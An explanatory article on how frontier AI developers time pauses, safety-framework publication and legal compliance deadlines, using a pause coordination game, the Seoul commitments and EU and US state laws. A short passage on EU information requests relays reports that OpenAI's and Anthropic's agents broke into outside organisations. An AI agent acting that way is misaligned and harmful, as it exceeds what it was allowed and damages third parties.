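# Coordinated timing of compliance deadlines and pauses among frontier AI developers

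## What it means for AI developers to coordinate on timing

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies face legal deadlines, promised dates for publishing safety policies, temporary pauses in training, and fixed waits before a new model may help build its successor. Coordination on timing means that a developer decides when to act partly based on what it expects the others to do. For example, two developers have coordinated if each stops training because it expects the other to stop, even if they never spoke, but not if they stop in the same week because each happened to find a fault.

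"Pause" here means a temporary stop to a named activity, such as training, internal use, testing or release. "Pacing" is broader and means slowing development so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping anything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that pacing does not mean halting model training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run.

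### Who the frontier developers are, and how close they stand

A leading model costs billions of dollars to develop, which keeps the field small. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the industry in the second quarter, counted five companies that had been able to spend that much and judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic were getting results for the money. By autumn, Google had joined them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. That tied it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place.

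Gaps of this size are hard to distinguish from noise. An earlier Epoch analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Fable 5.1 at 164, two points below the October figure for the same model. Lee also found that Astra led in mathematics while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

All three companies then released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But it leads only at its maximum setting. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower.

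Amodei estimated in the November essay that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The Associated Press reported the estimate in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers include large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu.

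A delay of a few weeks can use up much of a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is three months, or about thirteen weeks, ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps going at full speed. A six-week delay, the minimum Anthropic announced in November, would use up nearly half of that lead. If the lead were only one month, the same delay would be enough to put the rival ahead. If it were six and a half months, the delay would use up about a fifth of it.

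### Four ways to fix the moment

The simplest way to set a time for action is to choose a calendar date. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run (the initial stage of training) from November to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. A date that applies to several developers is a common date. Everyone can tell when a common date has arrived, but it may come too early for one model and too late for another, because dangers don't emerge on a fixed schedule.

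A trigger ties the duty to an event instead, such as failing a safety test or reaching a capability level. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that pacing, if it becomes necessary, should start from thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Policy would push a developer to move resources away from its riskiest research only if that developer exceeded a threshold. A trigger follows the risk more closely than a date does, but the leading developer will usually reach it first and have to slow down while those behind it need not.

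A rule can set how long a developer waits without setting when the wait starts. Anthropic, for example, will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. If every developer adopted that rule, their waits might never overlap.

Finally, a developer can make a conditional commitment, which holds only if rivals act or lapses if they do not. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by the software commentator behind Tech Trenches, describes Anthropic's first slowdown pledge as one that applied only if every rival did the same. It calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival never will.

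Real arrangements mix these. Anthropic's January date has a trigger attached, since the company will extend the delay if its safety and security progress falls short. Conditions can also be too vague to act on. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be. None of them had a clear answer, and without a number nobody can tell when the condition holds.

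### A game with two developers

Whether setting a time leads rival developers to act together depends on what each stands to gain, which a simple game can make precise. The game has two equally advanced developers, A and B. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to pause or continue training its next model. The payoffs are illustrative and cover everything a developer cares about, including safety and revenue.

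| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A continues | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A and B both pause, each gets 4, and neither has a reason to resume training alone because it would then get 3. Pausing together is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. Both continuing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that paused alone would fall from 2 to 0. The two outcomes in which only one developer pauses are unstable, because the one that paused would gain by resuming (2 instead of 0) and the one that continued would gain by pausing (4 instead of 3).

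So there are two stable outcomes, and both developers prefer the same one, but they can still end up in the other. This is a coordination game, a situation in which each party wants to act only if it expects enough others to act too.

How confident must A be? Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B pauses.

- Pausing earns A 4 with chance *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages 4*p*.
- Continuing earns 3 with chance *p* and 2 otherwise, which averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*.

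Pausing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 2/3. At even odds A expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from continuing, so it continues. At 80% it expects 3.2 against 2.8 and pauses. (At exactly 2/3 the two choices are equal. There is a third equilibrium at that point, in which each developer pauses with chance 2/3, but the slightest change in expectations upsets it.)

The threshold comes from two differences in the table. If B pauses, A gains 1 by pausing as well. If B continues, A loses 2 by pausing. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/(2 + 1). Anything that reduces the loss from pausing alone lowers the threshold. If the payoff for pausing alone were 1 instead of 0, the loss would shrink to 1 and the threshold would fall to 1/2.

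In a symmetric game with two equilibria, like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a party would choose if it gave the other a 50% chance of pausing. Here, that is for both developers to continue training. Both would be better off if they both paused, but continuing is safer when neither knows what the other will do. Two developers that both want the pause may therefore keep training only because each doubts that the other will pause.

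Coordinating a pause is harder with more rivals. Suppose a developer that pauses gets a payoff of 4 if every rival also pauses and 0 otherwise, while one that continues gets 3 if every rival pauses and 2 otherwise. Pausing is then the better choice only if the chance that all the rivals pause is above 2/3. If rivals decide independently and are equally likely to pause, each must be about 82% likely to do so when there are two of them, and about 90% likely when there are four.

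### When continuing alone pays too well

Suppose the developer that continues alone earns 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the extra weeks bring it customers it will keep. Pausing still averages 4*p*, but continuing now averages 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Pausing would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a developer certain that its rival will pause does better by continuing, since it earns 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both developers to continue and earn 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each earn if both paused.

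The game stops being one of coordination when the payoff from continuing alone reaches 4. Coordination gets harder as the payoff approaches that point. At 3.5, the required confidence has already risen from 2/3 to 4/5.

A shared date can solve the coordination game. If both developers expect each other to stop on 1 March, each one's estimate of *p* passes 2/3 and neither gains by breaking the plan, so nobody has to enforce it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the date achieves nothing by itself, because a developer that is sure its rival will stop still does better by continuing. A penalty of more than 1 point for continuing would change the payoffs back to those of a coordination game, and the date would be useful again. A penalty of more than 2 points would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. The main difference between a voluntary date and a legal deadline backed by a fine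 is that the fine adds such a penalty.

The developers' public statements suggest that they face the coordination game. Amodei's September essay argues that a coordinated strategy would allow time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing "will be well worth this cost", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. However, developers can easily make such statements without acting on them, and the same article lists competition, profit and the planned stock-market listings among the obstacles. The reward for continuing alone may also be growing, because faster development lets a developer gain more ground while its rival pauses for six weeks. The Associated Press reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified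 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speed-up coming from AI itself.

Even the payoff of 4 for a joint pause is open to dispute. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. If that is right, Amodei may value a full joint stop less than joint continuing, and no date, however reliably kept, would produce such a stop. A joint slowdown could still be worth 4 to him. The payoffs depend on which activity stops and for how long, so developers may agree about one kind of pause while disagreeing about another.

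### What a shared date requires

A date works in the coordination game by changing what each developer expects the other to do, which requires more than both knowing the date. Suppose a regulator writes privately to A and B, proposing 1 March, and both read the letter. A cannot tell whether B received it, so A may put B's chance of pausing below 2/3 and continue. B may also continue, because B suspects that A has this doubt. A public announcement with both companies in the room removes the problem by making the date common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

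Outside the table, the prospects of any common date or pause turn on three questions.

A pause that starts on the same date for every developer can affect them differently. In the game, A and B choose at the same moment from the same position, but real companies may be at different stages of training. A company about to begin pretraining can postpone it at fairly low cost, while a rival halfway through a run would have to leave expensive machines idle or find other work for them.

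The game reduces what each developer knows about the others' timing to *p*, but in practice developers have little to base *p* on. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run and that nobody outside will see the run begin. A rival might learn of a broken pause only months later, when a new model appears. The detection lag is the time between a developer changing course and its rivals finding out. Amodei's September essay presents outside evaluators, working inside each company with access like an employee's, as the key to checking any commitment to slow down.

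The table sets the payoff of a lone pause at 0, which may be too low or too high. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. A leader that pauses may lose less ground to followers than the length of the pause suggests, because followers learn from the leader and have less to copy when it slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen behind if they could not closely follow American developers. This effect is probably much weaker among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since none of them is far enough ahead for the others to depend on its work.

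## The Seoul commitments and their shared publication date

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company would control the most serious risks of its models, before the next summit in France. No law required them to meet this shared deadline. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a UK government press release of 21 May, lists the signatories, which include the largest American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. The French summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, 265 days after the press release.

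The conditions for a common date were close to ideal. The two host governments announced it along with every signatory's name, so it was common knowledge from the first day. Anyone can see whether a company has published a document, so the detection lag was close to zero. A company also loses little by publishing alone. If acting alone in the two-developer game meant a loss of 0.1 instead of 2, the confidence a developer needs that its rival will act would fall from 2/3 to about 9%, so a company would publish even if it thought its rivals were very unlikely to.

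### What the companies promised

The commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, require much more than publication. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a model had crossed one. It would also set out in advance what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold.

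OpenAI already had such a document. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the company scored each model's risks before and after adding safeguards. Under its thresholds, the company could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower.

The Seoul text set one publication date for all the companies, but each company's duty to stop applied whenever a model crossed a threshold that the company had chosen. Nothing in the arrangement would therefore make two companies stop in the same month. Governments had hoped to bring their own proposals on severe risks to the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies' duty to publish did not depend on those proposals.

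The text also allowed companies to change their approach later if they gave public reasons. The commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen behind could argue that the commitments no longer applied to it.

### Who published, and when

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed, which left thirteen signatories with one to write. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024), from that September, gives the same number. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The four new signatories, which brought the total to twenty, were the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the American startup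 Magic and the chipmaker NVIDIA. MLex (2025) noted how many of them were Chinese.

| First published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, around the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
| Late | NVIDIA (by March 2025) |
| Not found by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
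| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |

The last two rows follow METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks. METR treats IBM and Samsung separately because IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a stricter count, in which eight of the twenty signatories broke their promise, including all three Chinese ones.

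Nationality doesn't explain the gaps very well. Mistral, the best-known AI company in France, published nothing, even though France hosted the deadline summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that Chinese companies had made domestic safety commitments in language close to that of the Seoul commitments, so at least some of them were willing to make similar promises.

### What the rush before Paris shows

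Seven of the thirteen companies that had to publish a framework did so by the summit, counting xAI's draft, and six of those seven published in the final month. If all seven had published at random times over the 265 days, on average fewer than one would have published in that month, so the date clearly affected when companies published.

It is harder to say whether the shared date affected what the companies wrote, or whether they would have written anything without it. A company with a finished framework in November had good reason to hold it until February, when ministers and reporters would be paying attention. The table would show the same cluster of February publications whether companies had held finished frameworks or rushed to complete them.

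The shared publication date is also weak evidence of coordination. Each signatory had made its own promise to two governments and could keep it without considering the others. Later events support the simpler reading that the companies acted independently. Six signatories had not published a framework, yet none of the twelve companies that had published one withdrew it in response. All twelve were on METR's list at the end of 2025.

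Defenders of the shared date can argue that it led companies to write frameworks. A March review by METR (2025) covered twelve policies, up from the three it had found the previous August. Some of the nine additional policies would probably have appeared anyway, since Magic published its policy before joining the commitments. But it is hard to see what else would have led Naver, G42 and Cohere to write frameworks within the same nine months. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published, but this is weaker evidence for the date's effect because companies that are unwilling to write a framework may also be unwilling to promise one.

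Outsiders can hold a company to even a thin framework. xAI's included a commitment to share evaluation results, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) could fault the company for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Lawmakers have also built on the practice of publishing frameworks, and California now fines large developers that break their own. This reply is persuasive for the smaller signatories, but the largest developers would soon have been legally required to publish, so the Seoul date may have brought their frameworks forward by about a year.

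### Meeting the date without keeping the promise

Nine days after the Paris summit opened, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met their commitments. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta and xAI had each published a document by then. Counting published documents therefore overstates how well the commitments worked.

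It would be better to count the frameworks that contain the most important parts: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records each separately. Of the twelve frameworks, nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three, and three of those belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before Seoul. The shared publication date can therefore explain at most three new frameworks with all three parts, those from Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

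Checking only that a clause is present is a weak test, since the clause can be too vague to apply. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, used a stricter test, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

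- The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rested on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition attached.
- Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether a model may go ahead, the strongest part of their decision-making rules.

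These percentages measure frameworks against a demanding ideal, and a young industry was likely to score badly compared with nuclear power. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative because it shows that most signatories could have improved a great deal by copying each other. A framework that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 51%, almost three times the median.

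The six frameworks from the February rush also scored lower, averaging 17.5% against 29% for the three that predate Seoul. This doesn't prove that the deadline made companies careless, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks by the time of the assessment and most of the others had not. G42's score also needs some caution, since SaferAI helped write its framework. Without G42, the other five average about 16%.

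xAI shows how a company can meet a date and then retreat. Its February draft contained specific capability thresholds. The final version, released in August 2025, dropped them, according to Stelling and colleagues, who add that Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. METR nevertheless credits the final version with thresholds, quoting a passage about numerical limits that xAI "may utilize". Whether xAI has kept this part of the Seoul promise depends on whether an optional threshold counts as one.

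### After the deadline passed

Companies with frameworks have kept changing them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions in 2025, and Anthropic replaced version 2.2, from May 2025, with version 3 in February 2026. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were supposed to explain such changes. But Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company meant to strengthen or weaken its framework, because it didn't list the changes or give reasons for them.

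By mid-2026, companies were under pressure from other deadlines to revise their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, linked the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. It also found that the first four had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

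Two Seoul signatories in the index, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral received an F for safety frameworks, but Z.ai received a D-minus, just below the D for xAI, which has a framework. The institute attributed Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation.

NVIDIA is the only signatory known to have published a framework late, and it did so within weeks. The drop-off makes sense because a deadline gives a company a reason to finish by a certain day, but after that day, publishing next month looks little different from publishing next year. A new common date might have restored some of the pressure. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) listed the next summit for February 2026 in India, a year after Paris, but there is no sign that the summit set a new deadline for the missing frameworks.

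## Staggered legal deadlines in the European Union and the US states

There was no penalty for missing the Seoul deadline. Later laws carry penalties, but they spread similar duties over many dates between August 2025 and 2028, depending on the developer, the model or the jurisdiction. The dates are public, so each developer knows when its rivals' duties begin. It is much harder to tell whether those rivals are complying, especially before any regulator has the power to check.

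### Three dates for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and coding agents. A company that offers one in the EU must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Act classifies the most advanced models as carrying "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. According to a European Commission guide, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

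Three dates govern these duties:

- **2 August 2025.** The duties began for newly released models. The text of Article 113, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, starts the chapter on general-purpose models that day but leaves out Article 101, which contains the fines.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission gained its powers of enforcement. Until then it could not investigate, order changes or impose fines, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explained.
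- **2 August 2027.** Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date, under the third paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, or about eleven days of revenue.

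### What the grace periods reward

When duties apply for a year before fines do, developers can save money by delaying compliance. Suppose compliance takes three months to prepare and then costs €1 million a month. A developer that complied from the first day would have spent €12 million on running costs by August 2026. A developer that cared only about fines would have started preparing in May 2026 and avoided those running costs. In the two-developer game, the penalty for continuing was zero that year, so the legal date worked much like a voluntary one.

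The saving is smaller for a developer that has to do much of the work anyway. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities, as the leading ones do, mainly has to write up the results in the form expected by the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. A company with no safety staff could save the full €12 million in the example.

The extra time for older models gives developers a different incentive, which is to release before the cut-off. A model released on 1 August 2025 had two years before any duty applied, while one released a day later had no extra time. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* interprets the relief as also covering modified versions, if both the original and the modified version were out before the date. On paper, this gave developers a strong reason to release a whole family of models in July.

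The largest developers do not seem to have rushed releases to beat the 2 August cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Either company could probably have gained two more years to comply by launching a week earlier. xAI released Grok 4 in July, but there is no evidence that the law influenced its timing.

The relief for older models helped frontier developers little because it applies to individual models, not to companies. A frontier developer replaces its best model within months, and the replacement has to comply. Once the company has built the testing and reporting process for the new model, exempting the old one saves only some paperwork. The relief is more useful to a company that sells the same model for years.

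### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for the Commission that turns these duties into specific steps. Following the Code is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies. The Code was due by 2 May 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began.

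Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission set no deadline but asked existing developers to sign before 1 August, and CADE's *AI office opens signature process for General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the signatories' names would be public from that day. This made 1 August a common date in practice. The Commission announced about 26 signatories that day, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

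Signatures therefore clustered even more tightly than the Seoul frameworks did. Few companies have signed since. The September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, fewer than at the start. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI remain on the list, which includes no Chinese developers. Mistral had never published the framework it promised in Seoul, so a law backed by fines may have influenced it more than a voluntary promise did.

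Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Anthropic announced three days later that it would sign, and Google did the same on 30 July. Their decisions to sign after a large rival had openly refused suggest that neither was making its signature depend on everyone else's.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta must do so for all its duties. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

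That warning had little immediate force, because the Commission could not send such requests until August 2026. The main first-year reward for signing was the AI Office's promise to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. This was not worth much, because nobody faced a fine that year anyway. The lighter supervision that signatories could expect after August 2026 was a better reason to sign.

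Signing also took less work than complying, which a company that signed in July 2025 could take another year to do. As with the Seoul frameworks, the cluster of signatures is weak evidence of whether companies changed how they test or secure their models.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It expected to use its formal powers only where voluntary compliance failed, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls that year's supervision very cooperative. He runs a firm that represents model developers before the regulator, so he saw the supervision first-hand but also has an incentive to please his clients.

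The Commission began using its formal powers within a month. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the informal discussions.

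The second set is the best evidence that a year without fines led companies to wait. Publishing a summary is one of the Act's simplest duties, and more than 30 companies had not done it twelve months after it began to apply. Some may have had only older models, for which the deadline was still a year away, or may have believed the Act didn't cover them. It is also unclear how many companies have such duties, so the share that waited could be large or small.

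Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that the recipients included Chinese companies and that a request does not by itself establish a breach. It reports that the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more specific and probably the better guide to which companies got which questions.

A developer that ignored the August letters would risk a fine, even though their heading, "Simple request for information", could suggest that answering was optional. Mondaq notes that companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. Requests about the models themselves fall under a different article, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with such a request.

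OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests they received to incidents in which the companies' agents broke into outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

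The deterrent effect of a fine depends on the chance of receiving it. If the maximum is €600 million and the chance of paying it is 1%, the expected cost is €6 million, half of what the early complier in the example above spent. Two days before the powers began, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission had set up an enforcement team of 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can still watch a handful of frontier developers closely, so the chance of a fine is probably much higher for OpenAI than for a little-known company with a missing summary.

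### A deadline that moved six days before it arrived

The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applications, mark exams or assess loans. These duties fall mostly on the companies that build and use such systems, and only occasionally on frontier developers. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and moved them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

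Companies had months of warning. The Commission announced the proposal on 19 November 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported. Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026, and negotiators expected a deal in late April but did not reach one then. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, promised its approval in a letter of 13 May, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament passed the text on 16 June. The old date remained legally binding until the law took effect.

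A company in that position has to weigh two possible mistakes. If it prepares and the date moves, it has spent money sooner than necessary, perhaps on methods that later standards will make obsolete. If it waits and the date holds, it faces fines or has to withdraw a product. If the first loss is 1, the second is 4, and the chance of postponement is *q*, then the expected loss is *q* from preparing and 4(1 − *q*) from waiting. Preparing is better as long as *q* is below 80%.

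With even odds of postponement in November 2025, this company would have kept preparing. By the time Parliament voted, the chance of postponement was perhaps 95%, so waiting cost 0.2 on average against 0.95 for preparing, and the company would have stopped. An expected postponement can therefore halt preparation well before the law changes. Waiting could also encourage more waiting, because legislators find it harder to insist on the date when fewer companies are ready, and each company that notices this has more reason to wait.

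There is little evidence of how many companies stopped. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called the new law a trigger to move "from monitoring to implementation", which implies that some of its readers had only been monitoring. But A&O Shearman is a law firm that sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to describe its readers as unprepared.

The main argument for delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. These specify what a company must do to satisfy a general legal requirement, and without them the company has to guess. In its recitals, which state the reasons for the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that many countries had been late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. It argues that keeping the date would have raised costs too much and made the rules hard to put into effect.

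Supporters of the old date can point to the general-purpose rules. The Code for those rules was ten weeks late, and about fifty companies asked the EU to "stop the clock" in 2025, as ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act* recounts, but the EU kept the date and most of the largest developers signed it. The comparison is limited because general-purpose developers could begin with a guide and a year of informal discussion, while some makers of high-risk products need a certificate from an approved outside body. There must also be enough of these bodies to issue the certificates.

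The delay makes people whose job or loan applications pass through these systems wait sixteen more months for the Act's protections, and it leaves companies that prepared on time with an expense that their slower rivals avoided. It also widens a loophole. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, later units of the same model are exempt as long as the design does not change significantly. Unlike the relief for older general-purpose models, this exemption mostly has no end date. A company can therefore gain by launching before December 2027 and then leaving the design alone, even where a redesign would make the system safer.

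According to Lawfare, the Commission originally proposed a delay that depended on whether the standards and certification bodies were ready, with December 2027 as the outer limit. The final law uses fixed dates instead. These are easier to plan around, but if the standards are late again, companies will again face a deadline without them. Companies that expected a postponement were wrong in 2025 but right in 2026, so the next deadline will be less credible.

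### The same companies under four sets of dates

In the United States, California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers large frontier developers, which it defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, or 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion annually.

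New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which California does not require.

The table combines these dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

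| Date | Where | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California | Published frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Investigations and fines for general-purpose models; labels for AI-generated content |
| November 2026 | New York | Registration of developers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Machine-readable marks on content from systems already on the market before August 2026; bans on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
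| 1 January 2027 | New York | Frameworks and 72-hour incident reports |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | Stand-alone high-risk systems (moved from August 2026) |
| 2028 | Illinois | Audits |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | High-risk AI in regulated products (moved from August 2027) |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face nearly all of these deadlines. Each has had to manage severe risks under EU law since August 2025, publish its framework under California law since January 2026, and prepare to do much the same under New York law a year later. None of the deadlines requires them to stop training, testing or releasing anything at the same time. California's law comes closest because it requires developers to follow their published frameworks, which could include a promise to halt. But a company can change its framework if it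 publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law gives such a promise only limited protection.

### Does the earliest date become the national one?

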